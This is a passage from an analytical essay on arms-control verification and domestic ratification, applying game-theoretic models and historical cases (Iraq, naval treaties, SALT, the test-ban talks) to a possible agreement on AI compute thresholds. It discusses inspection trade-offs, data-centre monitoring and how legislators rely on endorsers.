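Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that fails, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. B loses *r* if the deal ends, and *g* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. If λ is 0.2, *k* is 1, *r* is 5 and *g* is 22, τ must be at least 0.6.

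The security requirement sets an upper limit on τ. A cannot credibly promise to forget what its inspectors learn, so it must prefer keeping the deal to exploiting that knowledge. Suppose the deal is worth 3 to A and a conflict is worth 2 + 2τ, because the access that raises τ also reveals targets. A would rather attack once τ is above 0.5, so B won't allow a higher τ. But A needs a τ of 0.6, so no deal is possible, even though restraint would leave both better off.

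An inspection method that leaks less information can make a deal possible. If it reveals a fifth less for the same chance of detection, conflict is worth 2 + 1.6τ to A, and B's limit on monitoring rises to 0.625. Any level of monitoring between 0.6 and 0.625 then supports a deal, although neither state's intentions have changed.

The states could also lower A's requirement. If new weapons were worth 17 to B instead of 22, a τ of 0.35 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less if B already has a hundred. Better satellites also help, because they let A see more without new access.

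If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a workable deal would always exist in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately see B start to arm and would be no worse off than if they had never made a deal. In Gan's model, deals can fail even though inspectors leak nothing, because he assumes monitoring is expensive. Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of employing inspectors, arguing that it is usually tiny compared with that of weapons. They also rule out false alarms, though they expect that a modest rate of them would change little.

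### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. Iraq is their clearest example of a state that refused inspections though it had little left to hide. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

American officials had good reason to want intrusive inspections. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But the places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office hid the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Washington was trying to have him overthrown,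 and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

As the previous section described, Baliga and Sjöström think that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies unsure whether he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject the common version of this explanation, that he was bluffing Iran, and cite work by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. The pattern of obstruction seems to fit a fear of assassination better than a bluff, since a bluffer could have been vague about any site. But the office that guarded Saddam had also hidden the weapons, so a state with weapons to protect would have blocked many of the same visits.

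Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to continue indefinitely. The United States also partly created the trade-off by backing coups, which made an inspector in a palace more dangerous to Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was easy to see, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspections. The British Admiralty thought no one could seriously doubt how many ships a country had. Aircraft were harder to verify because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have solved this problem, as it had in defeated Germany, where even the French admitted that Allied supervision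 worked. But Britain refused to accept similar inspections. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered that acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

A competing explanation is that governments limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference records, since each state tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive. The British case fits their model imperfectly, because ministers worried that inspections would show France how little Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth. Inspections can therefore harm a state by discouraging its allies, even apart from what its enemies learn.

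The Cold War evidence includes two cases in which negotiations failed and later ones succeeded. In one, the United States proposed in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in their own plants. The SALT I agreement of 1972 set similar limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better spy satellites and note that SALT limited launchers, which satellites could count, instead of missiles.

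*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the same change differently, though Jane Vaynman is an author of both accounts. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, so analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe say this had little to do with better satellites. Either way, the United States no longer needed inspections, but we cannot tell from these two cases which change mattered more. The 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, so it had a good reason to refuse the freeze regardless of what the inspections involved.

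Inspections that reveal less can make a deal possible, as the talks on intermediate-range missiles show. In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Officials later nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a Kellogg's cereal factory, and they decided that the United States could not accept it either. One obstacle was a Soviet plant that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would not. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that could check the size of the second stage through the closed canister. The 1987 treaty adopted this kind of limited inspection.

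Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, coming to believe that their generals were hiding disorder more than strength. When the Politburo discussed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. Mikhail Gorbachev may have judged the leaks harmless because he wanted a deal for other reasons, so it is difficult to say how much the sensor contributed to the success.

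These histories are good evidence that governments worried about leaks, but weaker evidence that this worry alone prevented agreements. Coe and Vaynman note that their three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how large the races were but not how often the trade-off blocked a deal. Their argument gets better support from Moscow's acceptance of inspections in Antarctica in 1959. It had no military secrets to lose there, which suggests that it did not oppose inspection on principle. American proposals are less reliable evidence, because Washington sometimes asked for inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

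### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

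To see how much the difference mattered, suppose that seismographs record 20 ambiguous events in the Soviet Union in a year. Inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. These are the chances that they find at least one secret test:

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 35% |
| Five | 60% | 92% |

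Neither number would have been very reassuring to a government that feared a single test, but one that worried only about a series of tests long enough to develop a new weapon might have settled for three. Daley says that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The technical evidence left room for such judgements. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters did the opposite.

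Soviet negotiators had long argued that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow worried mainly about revealing targets for a strike on its forces, and also disliked having a foreign authority on Soviet soil. In 1961, the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, so their locations were a valuable secret.

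But fear of espionage alone seems unlikely to explain a disagreement over four extra visits a year. The two sides also differed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside, and left underground testing legal.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate for a similar reason. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking what it makes may learn commercial secrets. Talks on an inspection protocol failed in 2001 after disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own defensive research, even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet biological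 weapons programme.

### Counting the treaties

Verification is less common in arms control than its fame suggests. At Uppsala University, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight:

- An independent body can check what states do.
- States report on themselves, but nobody checks.
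- States can raise concerns with one another, without any binding procedure.
- The agreement provides for no oversight at all.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

The count records what agreements contain, not whether states kept them, and it leaves out negotiations that failed, such as the attempt at a complete test ban in 1963. It therefore cannot show that verification helps states cooperate, or that cooperation declined when verification became less common. An agreement without oversight provisions may still have been closely monitored. The Washington naval treaty had none because states could learn enough from spies and newspapers.

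States also choose verification to suit the problem, so comparing compliance rates can make inspections look harmful even when they help. Suppose 40 pairs of states have an easy problem, sign agreements without inspections, and all comply. Another 20 pairs have a hard problem and insist on inspections, and 15 of them comply. Compliance is 100 per cent without inspections and 75 per cent with them, but if none of those 20 pairs would have signed without inspections, the inspections made 15 successful agreements possible.

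The opposite mistake, crediting inspections for arms cuts that better relations caused, is just as likely. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved at the end of the Cold War, which could have made them more willing both to admit inspectors and to cut their arsenals. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman think that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary. To test which view is right, researchers would need to compare similar negotiations, including failed ones, in which the available inspections differed for reasons unrelated to how much the states wanted a deal. The paired Cold War cases come closer to this than the count does, although more than one thing changed in each pair.

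### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. They rate each technology on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors are likely to find nearby. They rated 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed position on these scales over time.

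| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | Warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on national intelligence or restrict inspectors' access. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are possible, often with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

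Nuclear inspections reveal little about a country beyond its nuclear programme, because nuclear plants are not closely integrated with the rest of its industry and armed forces. Inspectors have to go inside, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no security concern beyond the civil nuclear programme.

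Limits on space weapons became harder to agree on over time. Early satellites had few uses, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle wasn't a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

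Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same group, with "insurmountable challenges" for anyone trying to control it. Their data do not test this directly, since they exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left these out partly because states have had little to gain from limiting them. They also have in mind a ban on military uses, which would require inspectors to examine the inner workings of an AI system. Their argument, like Dodge and Hochberg's similar objection, is weaker against a compute threshold.

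Inspectors would still have to establish the size of a training run, which is not always visible from outside. It is hard to tell from satellite images whether the chips in a data centre are training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions. Daley places data centres between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems about right in terms of how easily outsiders can tell one use from another.

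AI chips are closer to satellites in how far their civilian and military uses are integrated. One cluster of chips may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and an army. An inspector who checks a training run there could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Some of this would help a rival sabotage the data centre, and much of it would help the rival build a better one. Helping the rival build counts as a security cost in Coe and Vaynman's model, because the rival's possible responses include building up its own forces.

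Governments can partly choose where they stand on this scale. They could confine the largest training runs to separate sites that do no military work, much as nuclear plants stand apart from army bases, so that inspectors would learn less. But B would also have to show that its other data centres were not hiding a run, and those hold the secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accepted a similar gap. It provided extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives relevant to a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the arrangement, arguing that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign.

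Chatham House, the British policy institute, writes that China cannot accept verification that gives a third party access to confidential model weights and training processes. Inspectors could check a compute threshold without reading the weights, though examining a suspicious training run closely might reveal some of the training process. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. If that is right, less revealing inspections would not help, because the two countries would have no shared interest to protect.

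### When better analysis leads to less access

AI could itself help inspectors by finding patterns in power readings, satellite images and chip records that human analysts would miss. Daley argues that it could also make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a deal almost identical to the reference agreement and describes a loop:

1. Better analysis extracts more from any set of data. A series of harmless compliance reports might reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and more powerful systems could later extract still more from stored records.
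2. B, fearing this, restricts the data it provides.
3. A is left with more doubt about whether B is complying.
4. Opponents of the deal in A use the doubt to demand stricter verification.
5. A asks for more access, which adds to B's original fear.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) thinks that small satellites make agreements more likely because they work from outside the monitored state and collect nothing that the monitoring state could not have collected anyway. Tools that need the monitored state's cooperation must offer "demonstrable control", meaning that this state can limit what they collect and confirm what they have collected. A fixed camera meets this standard fairly well because the monitored state can check its resolution and where it points. A human inspector meets it less well because nobody can check what an inspector remembers. AI analysis meets it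 very badly because states keep their algorithms secret and cannot be sure what an algorithm will infer. Vaynman concludes that using AI for monitoring would make agreements less likely overall, though this was a forecast rather than a finding from actual inspections.

Better analysis can help or hurt the chances of a deal, depending on whether it increases detection or leakage faster. Suppose state A inspects state B, and each unit of access gives A one unit of detection and one unit of other useful information. A needs 0.6 units of detection and B can tolerate leaking 0.65 units of other information, so access between 0.6 and 0.65 works for both. Suppose better software then raises detection per unit of access by 20 per cent and leakage by 50 per cent. A now needs access of only 0.5, but B can allow no more than 0.43, so no level of access works for both. If leakage had risen by only 10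 per cent, B could have allowed 0.59, and the range of workable deals would have grown.

Politics can then widen the gap. With access of 0.43, A's detection is 0.52, short of the 0.6 it wanted. If opponents use the remaining doubt to raise the standard to 0.7, A must ask for access of 0.58, and the gap between the two sides grows from 0.07 to 0.15. The cycle repeats only if A's larger request makes B more afraid. That is plausible between hostile states, and something like it may have happened in Iraq, where each demand to see another sensitive site could look like part of a plot. But Daley argues by analogy and does not measure how quickly detection or leakage improves.

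The loop could be broken in several places, most directly by stopping inspections from leaking other information. Daley wants monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what information has left the building, roughly as the X-ray sensor did for missiles. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI against a determined state.

Governments could also agree on what counts as adequate verification before opponents have a particular treaty to attack. They would have to decide the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. In 1963 the superpowers never settled the equivalent question for nuclear weapons, whether a single secret test mattered or only a series. Daley suggests that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together and measure what each method detects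 and how much sensitive information it reveals. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the later test-ban treaty used some of their methods. Their work took two decades, which is far too long for AI because better algorithms could make a threshold obsolete in a few years.

Another possibility is to reduce the value of what inspectors learn. Once commercial satellites have photographed a military base, its location is no longer much of a secret. If both governments published their total stocks of chips, an inspector who confirmed the numbers would reveal less. A could also stop the activities that make its inspectors dangerous. American efforts to overthrow Saddam made it much harder for him to open his palaces to inspectors, and cyberattacks on Chinese data centres would probably have the same effect on Beijing.

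The states could also choose a rule that is easier to check. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers might have verified a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, without any inspections, but the ban would have done enormous damage to their economies. The cap on chip ownership discussed earlier is a milder version of this. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips, but they would not need to know what the declared ones were computing. However, the cap would also restrict every hospital, university and company that wanted more chips for ordinary work.

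## How does uncertainty about ratification at home change the negotiation?

A deal that suits both governments can still fail at home, because the hospitals, universities and companies that a chip cap would hurt have representatives. Robert Strauss, who negotiated for the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said he spent as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement abroad, then each takes it home to a ratifier who must accept or reject it unchanged. Any amendment reopens the talks, so the agreement has to lie in both countries' win-sets, meaning the agreements each country's ratifier would accept.

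Putnam defines ratification as any decision that a country needs in order to approve or carry out a deal, whether or not anyone votes. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London naval treaty. China also has ratifiers under this definition.

### Win-sets on a line

Suppose A and B have settled everything except how many times a year A's inspectors may visit B's data centres. A's ratifier insists on at least four visits, and B's ratifier will accept at most eight.

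| Visits a year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ratifier accepts | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B's ratifier accepts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Deal possible | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

If the negotiators split the overlap evenly, they agree on six visits. Suppose A needs 67 of 100 senate votes instead of 51, and the 67th most willing senator wants at least six visits. The overlap shrinks to between six and eight, and its midpoint rises to seven. A gains a visit because its senate is harder to satisfy. But if the 67th senator wanted at least nine, there would be no deal.

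American negotiators openly use the difficulty of ratification as a bargaining advantage. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam thinks such claims are less credible from an entrenched dictatorship, because everyone assumes that it can overrule objections at home. A Chinese negotiator might therefore face real resistance from the army or a ministry and have trouble convincing the Americans of it.

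A state can also break its word without meaning to, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is voluntary: a state breaks its promise because it gains by doing so. Better inspection can deter that, but it cannot help a government whose legislature votes no. Other governments may be unable to tell the two apart. If Washington signed the reference agreement and Congress then failed to make companies declare their training runs, Beijing would have to guess whether the president had been unable to keep his promise or had never intended to. Putnam adds that a negotiator may pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one.

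At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the other leaders worried about whether Jimmy Carter could deliver on his promise to decontrol American oil prices. Before the summit, he sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn to help persuade the West German chancellor that immediate decontrol was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible. A negotiator should want the other side to believe that the proposed deal will certainly be ratified and that one slightly better for them will not.

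### Why asking the ratifier may not help

*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) separates uncertainty between governments from uncertainty within one. If government A's negotiator knows what his own ratifier will accept but government B does not, the talks may break down, but A will not sign a deal that its ratifier would reject. If A's negotiator does not know either, a deal he signs may fail ratification. Iida finds that he may still expect to do better than a negotiator with no ratifier at all.

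Suppose A and B are dividing a gain worth 10, which they would split evenly if neither needed ratification. There is a 90 per cent chance that A's ratifier will accept a share of 7; otherwise it will insist on 8. B does better to offer 7, which leaves it an average of 2.7, than to offer 8 and keep 2. A's average is then 6.3, more than the 5 it would get without a ratifier, even though one deal in ten fails. This hypothetical example shows why a negotiator might not be in a hurry to remove the need for ratification.

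Kibris (2010), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, asks why the negotiator cannot simply find out what the ratifier wants. Her model places policies on a line. The foreign executive's favourite policy is at −1 and the domestic executive's is at 0, but without an agreement policy stays at 1. The ratifier's favourite, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the ratifier knows where. It is therefore more hawkish than its own executive but still wants some cooperation. Each player's loss is the distance between the policy and its favourite. The game has three stages:

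1. The ratifier makes a public statement about *t*, which costs nothing and may be false.
2. The two executives bargain, allowing for the chance that the ratifier will reject their agreement.
3. The ratifier chooses between the agreement and the existing policy.

The ratifier accepts an agreement at *a* if the agreement is no further from *t* than the existing policy is. When *a* is 0 or more, the probability of acceptance is (1 + *a*)/2. Kibris assumes that the executives maximise the product of their expected gains, which here is [(1 + *a*)/2]² × (1 − *a*)². If they have learned nothing about *t*, this product is largest at *a* = 0, so they sign the domestic executive's favourite policy and the ratifier rejects it half the time.

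The ratifier could prevent this by honestly stating which policy it prefers, but it has a reason to lie. Suppose its favourite policy is 0.8 and the executives believe whatever it says. If it admits to 0.8, they will offer 0.6, the least it would accept, which is no better for it than the existing policy. If it claims 0.9, they will offer 0.8, exactly what it wants. Every ratifier with something to gain would exaggerate, so the executives cannot rely on such statements.

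Vaguer statements also fail to convey information. Suppose the ratifier says only whether *t* is above or below 0.4, and the executives would respond to "below" with an agreement at 0 and to "above" with one at 0.4. A ratifier at 0.3 is closer to 0.4 than to 0, so it would falsely say "above". Kibris concludes that no statement conveys anything in equilibrium. For a risk-averse domestic executive, part of Kibris's argument relies on a computer search that leaves a tiny range of cases unchecked.

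Risk aversion reduces ratification failures because a cautious executive moves the agreement towards the ratifier. If the domestic executive's loss grows with the square of the distance, the formula puts the agreement at 0.2 and the chance of ratification at 60 per cent. That chance never exceeds two thirds, however cautious the executive is. Kibris finds that a hawkish legislature prefers a cautious executive for this reason, although caution usually weakens a negotiator.

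Her main case is the Turkish parliament's vote of 1 March 2003 against letting 62,000 American troops cross the country to invade Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 soldiers were already waiting off the coast. Woodrow Wilson was similarly confident that the Senate would ratify the Treaty of Versailles. These cases show that governments misjudge their own legislatures, but they don't show that legislators had exaggerated their demands, which the model requires.

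Statements could become informative if making them hurt moderate legislators more than hawkish ones, as with the costly signals discussed earlier. Kibris doubts that this is usually true of hearings, speeches and resolutions. Opinion polls may not solve the problem either. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, finds that polling the ratifiers before the talks can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint on the negotiator.

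### The best offer to an unpredictable ratifier

If the negotiators cannot find out how ambitious a deal the ratifier will accept, they have to weigh a more ambitious deal against a higher risk of rejection. Suppose deals are scored from 0, for no agreement, to 10, for the most ambitious limit on AI development that either negotiator wants, and a ratified deal is worth its score. Suppose also that the ratifier accepts any deal up to some maximum score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 9.

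A deal at 3 is sure to pass and is worth 3. A deal at 6 passes half the time, so it is also worth 3 on average. In between, a deal at *x* passes with probability (9 − *x*)/6 and has an average value of *x*(9 − *x*)/6. The average value is highest, at about 3.4, for a deal at 4.5, which passes 75 per cent of the time.

The next table keeps the middle of the range at 6 and varies its width. A limit below zero means the ratifier would reject any deal.

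| Ratifier's limit | Best offer | Chance of ratification | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 5 to 7 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 3 to 9 | 4.5 | 75% | 3.4 |
| 1 to 11 | 5.5 | 55% | 3.0 |
| −4 to 16 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| −8 to 20 | 10 | 36% | 3.6 |

Negotiators are cautious when they are slightly uncertain about ratification, but they ask for more when they are very uncertain. If the highest offer that would be ratified is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 8, lowering an offer from 5 to 4 raises the chance of ratification by 25 percentage points. If the range is −8 to 20, the same concession adds less than 4 points, so negotiators have little reason to ask for less than they want.

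Köke and Lange (2013), in *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, model climate treaties in which each country's negotiator knows his own view of the benefits of cutting emissions but not that of the pivotal voter, whose support decides ratification. As the voters become harder to predict, the cuts in the treaty first get smaller and then return to the level the negotiators prefer. The journal version, *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints* (2017), keeps this result and adds that ratification constraints can increase the total gains from a treaty, partly because more countries may join the talks.

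In Kibris's model, the ratifier knows its own preferences but hides them. In Köke and Lange's, voters may change their minds between the signing and the vote, as many did about nuclear power after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Honest conversation would not remove that uncertainty, because voters cannot disclose preferences they do not yet have. A serious AI accident or an election might similarly change support for an AI agreement before ratification.

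It also matters whether such events move every country's voters together. Köke and Lange find that a treaty should require all the negotiating countries to ratify if they do, but that it can be better to let the treaty take effect with fewer ratifications if voters' views change independently. An agreement between only the United States and China would need both to ratify. In the example with limits between 3 and 9, adding a second country with an independent ratifier would lower the best offer from 4.5 to 3, because both would accept 4.5 only 56 per cent of the time. If an accident alarmed both publics equally, the best offer would stay at 4.5.

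### Does a constrained negotiator gain?

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from being constrained at home. In *Strategic Ratification* (2007), Humphreys tests this idea in a setting where everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any deal to none, so the usual win-set argument would give the ratifier no influence. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and delay leaves all three players worse off. Unlike in most earlier models, the ratifier can reject a deal in the hope of a better one later.

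When negotiators are dividing money, a ratifier affects the outcome once it receives even a small part of one side's share. If it receives nothing, it has no reason to block a deal. Suppose each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 20 per cent for A's negotiator and 10 per cent for B's. When B makes the offer, A gets 29 cents of each dollar. If A also has a ratifier who receives a small part of A's share and loses only 5 per cent per round, B has to offer enough to satisfy this more patient player, and A's total share rises to 66 cents.

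That supports Schelling, but Humphreys also gives an example in which both negotiators lose. They are impatient and bargaining over two issues, and one of them has to placate the ratifier. She does so by giving way on the issue she cares about less, which is the one her counterpart cares about more. His payoff falls from 9 to 8.3 and hers from 10 to 9.7.

In another of Humphreys's examples, a negotiator does best with a ratifier who is extreme on the issues that divide the two negotiators but shares their position on the issues where the negotiators agree. All players in this model know one another's preferences, so the model cannot show how much of the gain would remain given the failures that Kibris describes.

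### Inspection as a term of the deal

None of these papers treats the strictness of inspection as something to bargain over, so what follows is an inference from them. A ratifier may reject a deal for fear that its inspections are too weak to catch cheating or so strong that they would expose too much. If the same rules applied to both countries, both objections could arise in either one. For example, an American senator might want inspectors in every Chinese data centre, then change her mind on learning that Chinese inspectors would visit data centres in her own state.

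In some conflicts all the ratifiers want to move the deal in the same direction, while in others they pull in opposite directions. Putnam argues that divisions of the second kind can make agreement easier. In his illustration, 45 per cent of ratifiers will accept only one version of a deal, 45 per cent will accept only another, and 10 per cent will accept either. If the two versions are strict and light inspection, each can win 55 per cent of the vote, so a negotiator who needs a simple majority can agree to whichever the other country prefers. But an American treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so neither version would pass there.

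Uncertainty is also harder to deal with here than in the ambition example, where the negotiators could always settle for a modest deal that was sure to pass. Suppose the strictness of inspection is scored from 0 to 10. A's ratifier fears cheating and requires a minimum somewhere between 2 and 8, while B's fears exposure and will accept a maximum somewhere between 4 and 10. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two are independent, a score of 6 gives the best chance that both will ratify. Each accepts it two thirds of the time, but both accept it only 44 per cent of the time.

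If the negotiators could halve each range around its midpoint, the chance would rise to 69 per cent. But by Kibris's reasoning, A's ratifier has a motive to overstate the inspections it needs, and B's ratifier has a motive to overstate the harm they would do. Putnam suggests that a negotiator can prove a deal is unacceptable at home by submitting it and letting it fail. A favourable trial vote is less reliable evidence that a deal would pass. On 6 February 2003, the Turkish parliament let American advance teams prepare Turkey's ports and airfields, and both governments wrongly took this as a sign that it would admit the troops.

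Humphreys's results suggest that a hawkish ratifier would help A's negotiator most on issues where the governments disagree, such as how many chips each may own. The ratifier could hurt both governments if it demanded something neither wants, such as foreign inspectors at military computing sites.

Inspections that reveal less would ease the trade-off between transparency and security for ratifiers as well as for governments. In the example above, suppose a new method reveals a third less at every level of strictness. The negotiators can then choose a strictness of 8, which always satisfies A's ratifier and satisfies B's 78 per cent of the time. But B's ratifier has to believe that the method reveals less. Legislators who cannot judge this themselves would have to rely on informed endorsers, as they do in a model by Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff.

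## When does an outside endorsement help ratification, and when does it hurt?

The informed endorsers legislators rely on usually want something from a deal themselves. *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1996) includes such endorsers in a model of trade talks, in which an executive bargains with a foreign government and the legislature then ratifies or rejects the result. Domestic lobbies can give the legislature information it lacks about the deal. In the model, this makes cooperation more likely, especially where there would otherwise have been none. Cooperation is less likely when government is more divided, meaning that the executive and the legislature want different things, though the legislature is better off when a deal does go through.

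### A legislature that cannot judge the deal

A small game with the same four players and invented numbers shows how this can happen. In the game, AI agreements range from 0 (no deal) to 10 (the most ambitious limit on development).

- The executive wants a 10.
- The foreign government refuses anything below some minimum, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The executive knows this minimum.
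- The legislature's favourite deal is 2.5, so it prefers any deal below 5 to no deal. It cannot tell how a particular deal scores.
- The endorser can tell, and publicly backs any deal up to its own limit.

The executive signs the highest deal the legislature will ratify, if the foreign government accepts it. The last column below shows the legislature's gain, which is how much closer the deal is to 2.5 than no deal is, multiplied by the chance of getting the deal.

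| Who informs the legislature | Deal that passes | Chance of a ratified deal | Legislature's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs to (full information) | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Nobody | None | 0% | 0 |
| One endorser, limit 3 | 3 | 30% | 0.6 |
| One endorser, limit 4 | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |
| One endorser, limit 7 | None | 0% | 0 |
| Two endorsers, limits 3 and 4 | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Two endorsers, limits 4 and 7 | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |

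Without an endorser, the legislature has to reject every deal, because it cannot judge the terms and the executive would sign a 10 if it expected ratification. Even a 3 fails, although everyone would have preferred it to no deal. If an endorser approves only deals of 4 or lower, the legislature can safely ratify what it endorses. An endorser with a limit of 7 does not help, because the executive would sign a 7, which the legislature likes less than no deal.

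A legislature does better with a hawkish adviser than with full information. If the legislature can see an agreement's score, the executive signs one that scores 5, which is barely acceptable, and keeps all the benefit. The executive must offer more when the legislature relies on a hawk, because the agreement has to satisfy the hawk. Adding a softer endorser raises the chance of ratification from 30 to 40 per cent but leaves the legislature worse off, because the executive then needs only that endorser's approval.

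An executive that prefers an agreement at 3 would not need an endorser. It signs a 3 if it can, accepts nothing above 6, and signs something 60 per cent of the time. The legislature ratifies these agreements without understanding them because, on average, they are well worth having. It would have rejected the few that score above 5 if it had understood them.

Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, find that elections affect both the terms of a trade agreement and its chance of ratification. Without elections, more divided government leads to more protection in the agreement. A hawkish (here, protectionist) legislature strengthens the negotiator's bargaining position only under certain conditions, so Schelling's idea needs the same caution in trade as in Humphreys's examples.

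### How much an approval is worth

Real endorsers are less predictable than the ones in the table, and legislators have to judge them by their record. For example, a senator might vote for an AI agreement only if she thinks it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good, and she starts at 40 per cent. Suppose an expert backs every good deal and 30 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 deals like this one, he would back all 40 good ones and 18 of the 60 bad ones. His approval therefore raises her confidence to 40 out of 58, or 69 per cent, and she votes yes.

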